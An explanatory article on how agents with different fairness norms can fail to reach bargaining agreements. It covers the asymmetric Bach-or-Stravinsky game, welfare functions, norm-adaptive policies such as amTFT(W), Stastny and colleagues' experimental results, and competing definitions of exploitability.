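# Bargaining policies that adapt to different fairness norms, and how they can be exploited

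## How two fair-minded agents can fail to agree

In a bargaining problem, more than one agreement would leave every party better off, but the parties prefer different ones. Examples include a firm and its workers dividing the firm's profit, states negotiating a climate treaty, and litigants who would both save money by settling out of court. If the parties fail to agree, which is called breakdown, each gets its disagreement payoff, meaning whatever it has left without a deal. A strike reduces this payoff through lost wages and output, and a trial reduces it through legal costs.

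Two parties can each want a deal that is fair to both, know exactly what every deal is worth to the other, and still end up with no deal because they have different ideas of fairness. This differs from the familiar explanations of breakdown, in which somebody asks for too much or conceals how little they would accept. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call it normative disagreement and treat it as a problem for AI in particular, since companies may train negotiating systems separately before they meet.

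Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient Nash equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and a policy is a complete plan for what a player does after anything that may have happened so far. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise its own payoff by changing its policy while the other player's stays the same. An outcome is efficient (or Pareto-efficient) if no other outcome gives one player a higher payoff without giving another a lower one.

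The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation, poses a different difficulty. Both players do well if both cooperate, but each can do even better by betraying a cooperative partner. Both know what cooperating involves, and the difficulty is sticking to it. In the simplest bargaining problems, the difficulty is choosing an agreement, since nobody has a reason to break it once it exists.

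### Bach or Stravinsky with unequal stakes

Stastny and colleagues' minimal example is a variant of Bach or Stravinsky, a textbook game in which two people want to go to a concert together but have different tastes. Each chooses B (Bach) or S (Stravinsky) without seeing the other's choice. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
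| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather hear the other's favourite than go to different concerts, which gives both the disagreement payoff of 0. Attending either concert together is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0, and both equilibria are efficient.

The players can also compromise by watching one toss of a fair coin and both choosing B on heads and S on tails. On average, player 1 then gets (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and player 2 gets (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. They have to watch the same coin, because if each tosses their own, they mismatch half the time and average 1.5 and 0.75, which is worse for both of them than either concert. Players who meet repeatedly can get much the same effect by taking turns.

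The rules of the game leave open which of these to do, so each player follows a norm, a rule about which agreement to play for, what counts as a violation and how to respond to one. A norm can select the agreement using a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how well both parties do. Four welfare functions are common in the literature on bargaining.

| Welfare function | What it favours | Choice in this game | Average payoffs |
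|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest sum of payoffs | both choose B | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | the largest gain over disagreement for whichever party gains less | both choose S | 2, 2 |
| Nash | the largest product of the two parties' gains over disagreement | shared fair coin | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the efficient agreement at which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained | shared fair coin | 3, 1.5 |

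The sum of payoffs is 5 at B, 4.5 with the coin and 4 at S. The smaller payoff has the opposite ranking: 1 at B, 1.5 with the coin and 2 at S. Since disagreement is worth 0 to both players, their gains equal their payoffs, and the product of the gains is 4 × 1 = 4 at B, 2 × 2 = 4 at S and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 with the coin. A biased coin would give a smaller product, because if the coin lands on B with probability p, the product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which is greatest at p = 1/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is based on the most each player could get, which is 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, and the fair coin gives each of them three quarters of that.

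Theory has not singled out one of the four formulas as correct, because each has something the others lack. Suppose player 2's payoffs were measured in different units that made each of them four times as large. B would then give (4, 4) and S would give (2, 8). The utilitarian would switch from B to S and the egalitarian from S to B, while the other two would stay with the coin. Anyone who doubts that one party's payoffs can be compared with another's therefore has a reason to prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky formula. But the Nash formula can leave a party worse off after the available payoffs have grown, and under Kalai–Smorodinsky the ranking of two agreements can depend on a third that nobody chooses. None of the four formulas has every property that Stastny and colleagues list.

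Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, observe that no fairness axiom is universally accepted, and give an example with three goods and two people. One person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other at 35, 40 and 25. The division with the largest total gives the first person 80 and the second 40. The division that does most for the worse-off person gives the first 45 and the second 65. Perfect equality, at 35 each, requires throwing away one of the goods. Hosseini and Khanna gave similar problems to four language models from 2024 and compared the results with people's answers in an earlier study. People often chose to minimise inequality, but the models rarely did, and they also differed among themselves. Newer models have replaced all four, so the results are a poor guide to which fairness norms current systems follow, but they suggest that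 developers can build different norms into their products without intending to.

Suppose each player hands the choice to an agent with a fixed norm. A utilitarian agent for player 1 chooses B, an egalitarian agent for player 2 chooses S, and both players get 0. Each agent holds out for the concert its own side prefers, but the failure doesn't depend on greed. If the norms are swapped, each agent holds out for the concert that is worse for its own side, and both players still get 0. An agent that follows the coin does somewhat better against a counterpart that always chooses B, because they match half the time, for averages of 2 and 0.5.

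### Why symmetric games largely escape the problem

The ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky pays (3, 2) when both players choose B and (2, 3) when both choose S. This game is symmetric, meaning that if the players can reach payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). It is still a bargaining problem, because the players want different concerts. But if they let a shared fair coin pick the concert, each gets 2.5 on average, and the welfare functions no longer conflict. Compared with either concert, the coin raises the smaller payoff from 2 to 2.5 and the product from 6 to 6.25, and it gives both players the same fraction of their best outcome. The sum is 5 in every case, so a utilitarian has no reason to object to the coin.

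The agreement comes from impartiality, which writers on bargaining mostly take for granted. A welfare function is impartial if its ranking stays the same when the players swap places. In a symmetric game the two concerts are mirror images, so an impartial function cannot rank one player's favourite above the other's. The coin toss treats both players alike without reducing their total payoff. Stastny and colleagues conclude that every impartial welfare function recommends the toss, provided the players have a coin they can both see.

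That proviso makes the escape only partial, because agents can fail to use the coin or can settle on something less even-handed. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same kind of game, under its older labels Opera and Football, with different language models in the two seats. In one of the three modes of play, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, which favoured the model in the first seat, although the other model had correct information that Football gave it a higher payoff. Opera was also the first option on the list, so the seat and the order of the options are both possible causes. The pairs avoided breakdown, but the model in the second seat got less than it would have from Football.

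Impartiality can rule out some outcomes in asymmetric games too. Suppose one concert gives payoffs of (15, 10) and the other (1, 11). An impartial judge ranks (1, 11) equal to its mirror image (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players. So no impartial welfare function that ranks an outcome higher when it is better for everyone can favour (1, 11), and a player who insists on (1, 11) cannot plausibly claim to be defending fairness. The same test rules out neither concert in the running example, because neither (4, 1) nor (2, 2) is better for both players than the other, even if the payoffs in either pair are swapped.

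Parties may even disagree about whether their game is symmetric. If we measure each player's payoffs in the running example as a fraction of that player's best payoff, player 1 gets 1 from Bach and 1/2 from Stravinsky, while player 2 gets 1/2 from Bach and 1 from Stravinsky. This rescaled game is symmetric, which is why the two formulas that don't depend on units both give the coin flip. A party that thinks payoffs are comparable across people will deny that the rescaled game is equivalent to the original.

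### Negotiators that meet only after training

Stastny and colleagues consider a setting with two principals, the people or organisations for whom agents act. For example, two companies each train a system to negotiate on their behalf and deploy it without having agreed on the norm it should follow. One company might train its system to maximise total value, on the ground that this makes the most of every deal, while the other might give priority to whichever party comes off worse. Each company could defend its choice in public.

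Parts of this setting already exist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human intervention after trading began. In a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents haggled over books for Anthropic staff in six offices. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that half of those agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. Colliander also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. A rival developer could consult other lawyers and get a different answer. Both of Anthropic's markets contained only Claude models, which is arguably the easier case. In *Patterns and problems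 in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects real-world dealings between agents to increase soon, and reports that agents still stumble when they have to treat one another as peers with goals of their own.

Ordinary testing can miss the risk that two fair-minded agents will fail to agree. Researchers can test agents with the partners they trained with (self-play) or with partners that trained separately (cross-play). They commonly train several pairs, test every combination and compare the averages for self-play and cross-play. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) explains that a large gap means the agents depend on arbitrary conventions they formed during training.

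Agents can score much worse with unfamiliar partners than with their own, even when they have no conflict of interest. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which the players share a single reward. On one kitchen layout, agents that learned by self-play averaged 172 with their own partners (self-play) and 36 with partners from other training runs (cross-play). Chirra and colleagues then had current language models write the players as computer programs, testing and revising them in self-play. On the same layout, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 198 in self-play and 191 in cross-play, and Claude Fable 5.1's scored 200 and 196. A gap remains on some other layouts (on one, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 and 120), but more capable models have closed much of it in games with a shared reward.

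Capability alone probably would not do the same for a bargaining problem. Partners in a kitchen do not care which convention they use as long as they use the same one, so an agent that is good at guessing what a stranger will find natural has most of what it needs. In the asymmetric concert game, two agents can fully understand each other's aims and still have a principled reason not to go along with them. For this reason, Stastny and colleagues report cross-play between agents with the same welfare function separately from cross-play between agents with different ones. In their learning experiments, cooperation fell most sharply when the welfare functions differed.

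A principal cannot control the norms of the agents its own agent will meet, but it can decide whether its own agent sticks to one norm or accepts several. An agent for player 1 that always chooses Bach gets 4 against a counterpart that goes along and 0 against an egalitarian one that does not. An agent that starts with Bach but is willing to switch to Stravinsky can get 2 against the egalitarian. But a counterpart that would otherwise have accepted Bach may notice this willingness and hold out for Stravinsky, which also leaves the agent with 2.

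## What a norm-adaptive policy is and how much breakdown it prevents

An agent with a norm-adaptive policy follows different norms after different histories of play. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, for example, it might start with Bach and switch to Stravinsky if its counterpart won't go along. Stastny and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, along with an algorithm that produces such policies and experiments on how well they avoid breakdown. The agents were small neural networks playing very simple games, so the results are weak evidence about the language models that researchers have tested since. But the games are simple enough to trace why an agent with a fixed norm fails and what changes when it can adapt.

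### Norms and norm-adaptive policies, formally

A history h is everything a player has observed and done so far, and πᵢ(h) is what player i's policy does after it. Stastny and colleagues define a norm for a two-player game as a list of six items:

N = (Π₁ᴺ, Π₂ᴺ, p₁, p₂, Π₁ᵖ, Π₂ᵖ)

Π₁ᴺ and Π₂ᴺ are the normative policies of the two players, meaning the policies that comply with the norm. The tests p₁ and p₂ each take a player's history and return True if it contains a deviation that calls for a response, and False if it does not. Π₁ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are the punishment policies. A policy is compatible with the norm if it complies until the test returns True and punishes while the test does so:

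πᵢ(h) = πᵢᴺ(h) if pᵢ(h) = False, and πᵢ(h) = πᵢᵖ(h) if pᵢ(h) = True

In the repeated concert game, "both always choose Bach" becomes a norm once we add a rule for responding to a player who chooses Stravinsky. The simplest rule is to keep choosing Bach, which punishes the deviator because it gets 0 until it returns to Bach. "Both always choose Stravinsky" can be made a norm in the same way, and so can taking turns, with a rule for responding to players who skip a turn.

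Any equilibrium of a repeated game corresponds to a norm in this sense. The normative policies describe what happens while nobody deviates, and the punishments make deviating worse than complying. Folk theorems show that there are a great many such equilibria. If players care enough about the future, an equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

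The experiments use only welfare functions to choose the normative policies, but the definition does not mention welfare functions and allows other methods. Stastny and colleagues kept it broad enough to cover other disagreements between reasonable agents, such as what to believe when part of the game is hidden from them.

The second definition uses a set 𝒩 of at least two norms and a function Nᵢ that assigns one of them to each history. The function must be surjective, meaning that it assigns every norm in 𝒩 to at least one history. A policy is norm-adaptive if, after every history h, it does what some policy compatible with Nᵢ(h) would do.

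The definition of norm-adaptiveness sets a weak requirement. An agent that changed norms every hundred rounds, whatever its counterpart did, would meet it, because the number of rounds played is part of the history. Such an agent would resolve a disagreement only by luck. How useful a norm-adaptive policy is depends on its rule for switching norms, which the definition doesn't specify.

The switching rule can itself be a norm. Stastny and colleagues call a norm higher-order if its normative policies are themselves norm-adaptive. An example is "play your own favourite for ten rounds, and if that fails, let the shared coin decide". Two agents that accept the same concerts could still hold different higher-order norms if one waits for the coin while the other expects whoever has less at stake to give way. They are flexible about the outcome but disagree about the procedure for choosing it. People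 often find procedures easier to agree on than outcomes, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

### Policies that are easy to mistake for norm-adaptive ones

An agent that always follows the shared coin has a fixed norm, even though it looks accommodating. It follows the coin even when its counterpart always chooses Bach. A norm-adaptive agent could include the coin among its norms and stop following it when the counterpart ignores it.

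By contrast, an agent that accepts any offer neither tests for deviations nor punishes them. In the lopsided game with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), it would accept a demand for (1, 11), which no reasonable impartial welfare function supports. A norm-adaptive agent switches only among the norms in its set and can treat anything else as a violation.

A best-responder, which maximises its own payoff given the counterpart's policy, can look like a norm-adaptive agent from outside. In Bach or Stravinsky, both end up choosing Bach if the counterpart always does. They behave differently in games where a player can gain by betraying the other. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces such a game, the Coin Game. Two players move around a five-by-five grid where coins appear in two colours, one for each player.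 Collecting any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The combined score is highest when each player collects only its own colour.

Agents trained to maximise their own scores learned to grab everything, and averaged 2 points each when paired with each other. Agents trained to maximise the joint total averaged 68 with each other, but against a grabber they scored 58 points less than another grabber would have. A best-responder paired with one of these unconditional cooperators would take every coin it could reach, but a norm-adaptive agent would not if all its norms forbid taking the other player's coins.

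### Tit-for-tat with a welfare function

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that cooperates with cooperative partners without being easily exploited by selfish ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat does this by cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The Coin Game has no single "cooperate" move, so the agent has to learn how to cooperate. Their solution, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), trains two policies. One maximises the sum of both players' payoffs, and the other is selfish and serves as the punishment.

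During play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps an account of what its partner gains by departing from it. Each move by the partner adds a debit

D = Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, π₂ᶜ(s))

where s is the current situation, a₂ is the partner's actual move, π₂ᶜ(s) is the move the cooperative policy would have made, and Q₂ is the total payoff the partner can expect after a move if both cooperate from then on. Once the accumulated debit passes a threshold, the agent plays the punishment policy for k turns. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained, then clears the account and goes back to cooperating.

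In the Coin Game, two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each. Against a grabber, an amTFT agent scored 16 points less than another grabber would have, instead of 58 less. An amTFT agent's partner scored 33 points more by cooperating than by grabbing, and a new selfish agent trained against a fixed amTFT agent learned to cooperate.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this with a stricter strategy that turned permanently hostile once its partner made any move its own cooperative policy would not have made. Paired with a copy of itself, that strategy averaged only 2 points, no better than the grabbers. Because amTFT responds to how much the partner gains, it tolerates differences in style that leave the partner's payoff unchanged.

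amTFT does not tolerate differences over how to divide the gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich considered only games in which all cooperative policies split the total in the same way. They noted that in other games, agents would also have to work out how to share, and they left that question for others. They added that a designer could use amTFT with another idea of fairness by changing the cooperative policy's objective.

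Stastny and colleagues made this change in amTFT(w), which trains the cooperative policy on any chosen welfare function w. They also replaced the selfish punishment with a policy that minimises the other player's reward. They computed the debit from immediate rewards because long simulations of future play had produced false alarms. An amTFT(w) agent can cooperate or punish, but it cannot change w, so its norm is fixed.

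### Why the agent must check for disagreement before defection

One way fixed-norm agents of this kind can misread an honest disagreement is by failing to respond to it at all, as in the concert game. Suppose player 1's agent is utilitarian and keeps choosing Bach, while player 2's agent follows a norm that penalises inequality and keeps choosing Stravinsky. The utilitarian agent calculates that player 2 should have chosen Bach and received 1. Player 2 received 0, so its debit is −1. Player 2's agent calculates that player 1 should have received 2. Player 1 also received 0, so its debit is −2. Neither account reaches the threshold, because neither counterpart is gaining anything. Each agent keeps cooperating by its own norm, and both get 0 in every round.

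The opposite error occurs in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, which Stastny and colleagues designed to allow both cheating and good-faith disagreement. Two coins appear on the grid at a time. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together, and only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff, but one player benefits more from it than the other. A norm that penalises inequality therefore lets the player who benefits less sometimes take a Disagreement coin. Under the utilitarian norm, that coin counts as an extra gain, so the debit is positive, and a utilitarian amTFT(w) agent punishes the player for following an impartial norm.

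The norm-adaptive version, amTFT(W), takes a set W of welfare functions where amTFT(w) takes one, and proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses a starting w from W, either at random or in order of preference, and plays the cooperative policy for that w.
2. If the counterpart seems to be playing by another welfare function in W, it draws a new w from W and carries on cooperating.
3. If the counterpart seems to be defecting, it punishes in the same way as amTFT(w).

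The order of the last two steps matters because a single move can count as both a disagreement and a defection. Taking a Disagreement coin complies with the inequality norm and also yields a gain by the utilitarian account. An agent that tested for defection first would punish the move, and its counterpart, having followed its own norm, could then treat the punishment as an offence and retaliate. Testing for disagreement first prevents this, but it also means that a counterpart whose moves fit any norm in W goes unpunished, whatever its reasons for making them.

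Suppose that in the concert game, an agent that accepts both concerts meets one that insists on Stravinsky. If the flexible agent picks a concert at random and picks again at random after every mismatch, each pick has an even chance of success, so the pair misses one concert on average. The average is the same when both agents are flexible and both keep picking at random. If both instead switched concerts after each mismatch, they could keep missing each other forever. With ten equally likely norms that all lead to different outcomes, the average under random picking rises to nine missed rounds. Stastny and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent with a long list of norms should favour the ones its counterpart is more likely to hold. They also mention favouring the norms that the agent itself prefers, but that makes agreement harder with counterparts with opposite preferences.

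Drawing again cannot help if the two sets have no norm in common, because neither agent can then recognise the other's norm in the second step. Depending on the game, the agent either misses every concert or treats the unfamiliar norm as defection and punishes it. The sets have to overlap in the behaviour they produce, and the names of the formulas matter less. An agent with only the Nash formula and one with only the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula would still coordinate in the concert game, because both would follow the shared coin.

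Searching for overlap is an old idea in AI. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) had each agent state an "offer group", the set of joint moves it would accept. The deal was a move that appeared in every agent's group, and a fair arbiter chose if there were several. They required a rational agent that accepts one joint move to accept any other that pays it at least as much. An agent that follows a fairness norm may not meet this requirement. For example, an egalitarian agent for player 1 accepts (2, 2) but rejects (4, 1), which pays it twice as much. If it meets a utilitarian agent for player 2, the requirement would end the stand-off, since each agent would also have to accept the outcome that is better for its own side. The requirement does not help in the more natural case where each agent's norm favours its own side.

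Stastny and colleagues also describe amTFT(W) as a more general version of a method from Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999). Boutilier let agents include the state of a coordination mechanism in their planning, so they could weigh whether to enter or avoid a coordination problem. That method was for agents with shared interests, which have no reason to care which outcome the search reaches.

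### How fixed-norm agents did in the experiments

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games, chosen so that the temptation to cheat and the room for disagreement vary separately.

| Game | Can a player gain by cheating? | Can fair-minded players disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | yes | no |
| Coin Game | yes | no |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | no | yes |
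| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes |

One of the two learning methods was amTFT(w), with either the utilitarian function or an inequity-averse one. The inequity-averse function is the sum of payoffs minus a penalty proportional to the gap between the players' recent rewards. With a large enough penalty, it selects Stravinsky in the concert game, as the egalitarian formula does. These two functions were chosen largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them directly.

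The other method has no explicit welfare function. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, developed LOLA for situations in which both players are still learning. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters θ₁ in whatever direction raises its own expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other player's parameters θ₂ would stay put. A LOLA learner assumes that the other player is about to take a learning step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the size of the step and ∇₂ is the direction in θ₂ that raises V₂ fastest. It then tries to raise

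V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The last term rewards player 1 for actions that lead player 2 to learn something useful to player 1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat and cooperated.

To compare games with different payoffs, Stastny and colleagues used a normalised score. For each welfare function in the experiment, they measured how far the outcome had moved from disagreement towards the best that function could reach, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and they kept the highest of the fractions:

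score(π) = max over w of [w(π) − w(disagreement)] / [best possible w − w(disagreement)]

A pair that does everything one norm asks for gets 1, whichever norm it is.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs cooperated about as well as agents that had trained together. In games where fair-minded players can disagree about what is fair, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

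*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the payoffs behind these scores in an earlier account of the concert-game experiments. Across 40 training runs, separately trained utilitarian agents averaged 3.87 for player 1 and 0.97 for player 2, close to the ideal (4, 1). Separately trained inequity-averse agents got exactly (2, 2). A utilitarian agent paired with an inequity-averse one got (0, 0), regardless of which player had which norm.

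LOLA's results in the same game are arguably more worrying, because nobody had given its agents a norm. Pairs that trained together averaged (2.69, 1.34), while pairs that had not trained together averaged (1.30, 0.70), about half the total. The training runs clustered around always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky and alternating. Each run reached an efficient arrangement that some welfare function recommends, but which one it reached depended on chance. Two companies that used the same learning method and never discussed fairness could therefore deploy agents with incompatible norms.

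The evidence from LOLA in the asymmetric Coin Game is weaker. Most runs produced roughly egalitarian behaviour. For comparison, Stastny and colleagues labelled the runs slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". They found little extra failure between the two groups, as expected, since the groups barely differed. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins.

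Stastny and colleagues also excluded some runs from the amTFT(w) results for the concert game because agents trained on the utilitarian function had learned the egalitarian outcome instead. That is reasonable if the purpose is to compare agents with known norms, but it leaves out the practical problem that a developer can train an agent on one norm and get an agent that follows another. They also chose the training settings that came closest to each norm's ideal when agents played with their own training partners, which may have made the drop with strangers look somewhat larger than it would under other settings.

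### How much the adaptive agents improved matters

In the working draft, Stastny and colleagues tried flexibility in the concert game with a simpler procedure than amTFT(W). Before play, the agents announced which welfare functions they would accept. If the lists overlapped, both agents followed a norm drawn at random from the overlap. If not, player 1's agent fell back on its utilitarian policy and player 2's on its inequity-averse one. The average payoffs were as follows, with player 1's first.

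| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts utilitarian only | Player 2 accepts inequity-averse only | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

A single flexible agent prevents breakdown, whichever side it is on. The procedure makes coordination easier by letting agents announce their norms and requiring them to follow the one drawn. Stastny and colleagues later dropped the announcements and let amTFT(W) agents find a common norm through play. With uniform redrawing, the pairs' payoffs were close to efficient in the concert game, and coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

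An overlap still leaves two problems. A random draw between two efficient outcomes can be worse for both players than some third agreement. The players will also prefer different odds for the draw, so they have to agree on the odds before they can resolve the original bargaining problem.

The results for the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game are less clear-cut. The table gives the normalised score for each pairing, with one player's set in the rows and the other's in the columns.

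| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only the pairing in the top row breaks down. There, a utilitarian agent and an inequity-averse one score 0.12, which is a near-total failure. Making the inequity-averse agent flexible raises the score to 0.69. Making the utilitarian agent flexible raises it to 0.91, and so does making both flexible.

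But when the two players swap norms, the score is 0.92 without any flexibility. Whether different norms led to breakdown in this game therefore depended on which player held which norm. The likely reason is that the Cooperation coin benefits one player more than the other. An inequity-averse player who benefits less takes Disagreement coins as compensation, and the utilitarian agent punishes it. A utilitarian player in that position never seeks compensation, so its counterpart has nothing to object to. In the concert game, swapping the norms made no difference, because the players have to match exactly and an agent cannot simply take less than the other would allow.

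This asymmetry is a reason for caution about any general estimate of how much breakdown norm-adaptiveness prevents. With all pairings weighted equally, the average score is 0.70 when both agents have fixed norms, 0.85 when one is flexible and 0.91 when both are. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the one bad pairing. The other three fixed-norm pairings already average 0.90, above the 0.85 average with one flexible agent.

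Flexibility may even have done some harm when the agents already shared a norm. Two utilitarian agents score 0.82, and replacing the one in the column seat with a flexible agent lowers this to 0.69. Stastny and colleagues argue that adding norms to an agent's set never makes either player worse off, as long as the original norm stays in the set. That holds if the agent starts from its original norm and recognises its counterpart's behaviour correctly. An agent that starts at random can waste time on the wrong norm, and one that misreads a fellow utilitarian can abandon a norm that was working. The table gives no error margins, so its smaller differences could be noise, but a drop of 0.13 is large enough to raise doubts about the claim that flexibility does no harm.

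### What the agents knew, and who gained

The algorithm depends on knowledge that negotiators rarely have. Both agents had a correct model of the game, including each other's rewards. amTFT(W) uses those rewards in training and also during play, to work out what its counterpart gains from each move. Outside a laboratory, the parties may have different models of their situation, and each may have reasons to misstate what a deal is worth to it. An agent that is wrong about its counterpart's rewards could mistake an honest follower of a familiar norm for a cheat, or a cheat for an honest follower.

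The designer also has to choose the set W, a finite list of norms, in advance and program the switching procedure by hand. In these experiments the list had at most two norms, and every counterpart followed one or both of them, so the agents never met any other norm. If two developers wrote their lists independently, one agent might follow a norm that is missing from the other's list. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss the principles behind different welfare functions and agree on one, which would remove the need for a complete list, but they did not build such agents.

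A normalised score of 0.91 in the Coin Game shows that a pair avoided breakdown but not whose idea of fairness prevailed, which matters to a principal deciding whether to use a flexible agent. The score uses whichever welfare function is most favourable, so (4, 1), which is ideal by the utilitarian function, and (2, 2), which is ideal by the inequity-averse one, both get full marks, even though the first is worth twice as much to player 1. When only one agent is flexible, the other's idea of fairness will generally prevail. Stastny and colleagues point out that an agent open to both norms ends up following the inequity-averse one if its counterpart accepts nothing else.

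In a pure coordination game, where both players get 1 for matching on either of two options and 0 otherwise, a player never does worse by announcing that it will accept either option than by insisting on one. Stastny and colleagues include that game in their draft for contrast. In the concert game, two flexible agents get average payoffs of 3 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2, but player 2 can raise its own payoff to 2 by removing the utilitarian norm from its list. That lowers player 1's payoff from 3 to 2, and the normalised score does not fall.

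## What counts as exploiting a flexible agent

When player 2 gains at a flexible player 1's expense by accepting only Stravinsky, player 2 may be exploiting player 1, or may be an egalitarian who considers (2, 2) the fair outcome. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), notes that lower demands make a party more exploitable, while higher demands make conflict more likely. Weighing these risks requires a definition of "exploitable", a word that writers on games and bargaining use in at least four ways.

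### Four meanings of exploitability

Exploitability is usually defined for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The value of such a game is the payoff player 1 gets when both players play optimally. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of player 1's strategy as the value of the game minus the worst payoff the strategy can get. If a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock can lose every round, so the strategy's exploitability is 1. For a pair of strategies, *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages what each player could gain by switching to a best response, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

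This definition works badly in a bargaining problem. If the players in a zero-sum game each play their part of a different equilibrium, their strategies still form an equilibrium. In the concert game, doing this sends them to different concerts. Harming the other player also always benefits a zero-sum opponent, but it doesn't necessarily do so here. Player 1 can guarantee itself an average of 4/3 by choosing Bach at random one time in three, whereas always choosing Bach guarantees nothing. But a player 2 that holds the Bach agent to 0 also gets 0, so the gap of 4/3 measures vulnerability to spite or honest disagreement.

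For games that are not zero-sum, *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) uses the payoff against an opponent that best-responds. The upper limit is the most a player could get against such an opponent by committing to a strategy first, which is 4 for player 1 in the concert game. An agent that always chooses Bach reaches this limit, because player 2's best response is to go along. A norm-adaptive agent gets only 2, because player 2's best response is to insist on Stravinsky. The best-response loss, which is the shortfall from the limit, is therefore 0 for the stubborn agent and 2 for the flexible one. This measure favours stubbornness because it assumes that the counterpart will give way, and so it leaves out the losses when neither side does.

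A second meaning is the counterpart's gain from switching norms. If player 2 now plays by norm n, its switching gain against player 1's policy π₁ is

G(π₁) = max over n′ of V₂(π₁, n′) − V₂(π₁, n)

where V₂ is player 2's payoff and n′ is any norm it could adopt. A switch should count as exploitation only if it also costs player 1 something. When player 2 stops holding out for Stravinsky against an agent that always chooses Bach, it gains 1, but player 1 gains 4. Against a norm-adaptive agent, a flexible player 2 gains 0.5 by insisting on Stravinsky and player 1 loses 1. Stastny and colleagues have this sort of gain in mind when they warn that an agent that guesses its counterpart's welfare function and accommodates it is exploitable by agents that do not.

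The third meaning compares the outcome with a fair point, the pair of payoffs a party considers fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays (12, 12) in total and mutual defection pays (8, 8). The other agent will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the first cooperates in all four, which would pay (9, 14). The first agent gets more by accepting than it would from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky calls an agent exploitable if it accepts less than its fair payoff while its opponent gets more than the fair amount.

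That definition is awkward to apply to norm-adaptive agents, which have several fair points. If every norm in the agent's set counts as fair, then (2, 2) is fair and the agent hasn't been exploited. If its principal thinks the coin toss is fair and tolerates the other norms only to avoid breakdown, then (2, 2) is an unfair concession. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about a similar case. One argued that an agent is trivially exploitable if it changes its definition of fairness in response to other agents' definitions. Another replied that an agent could accept only changes that favour it.

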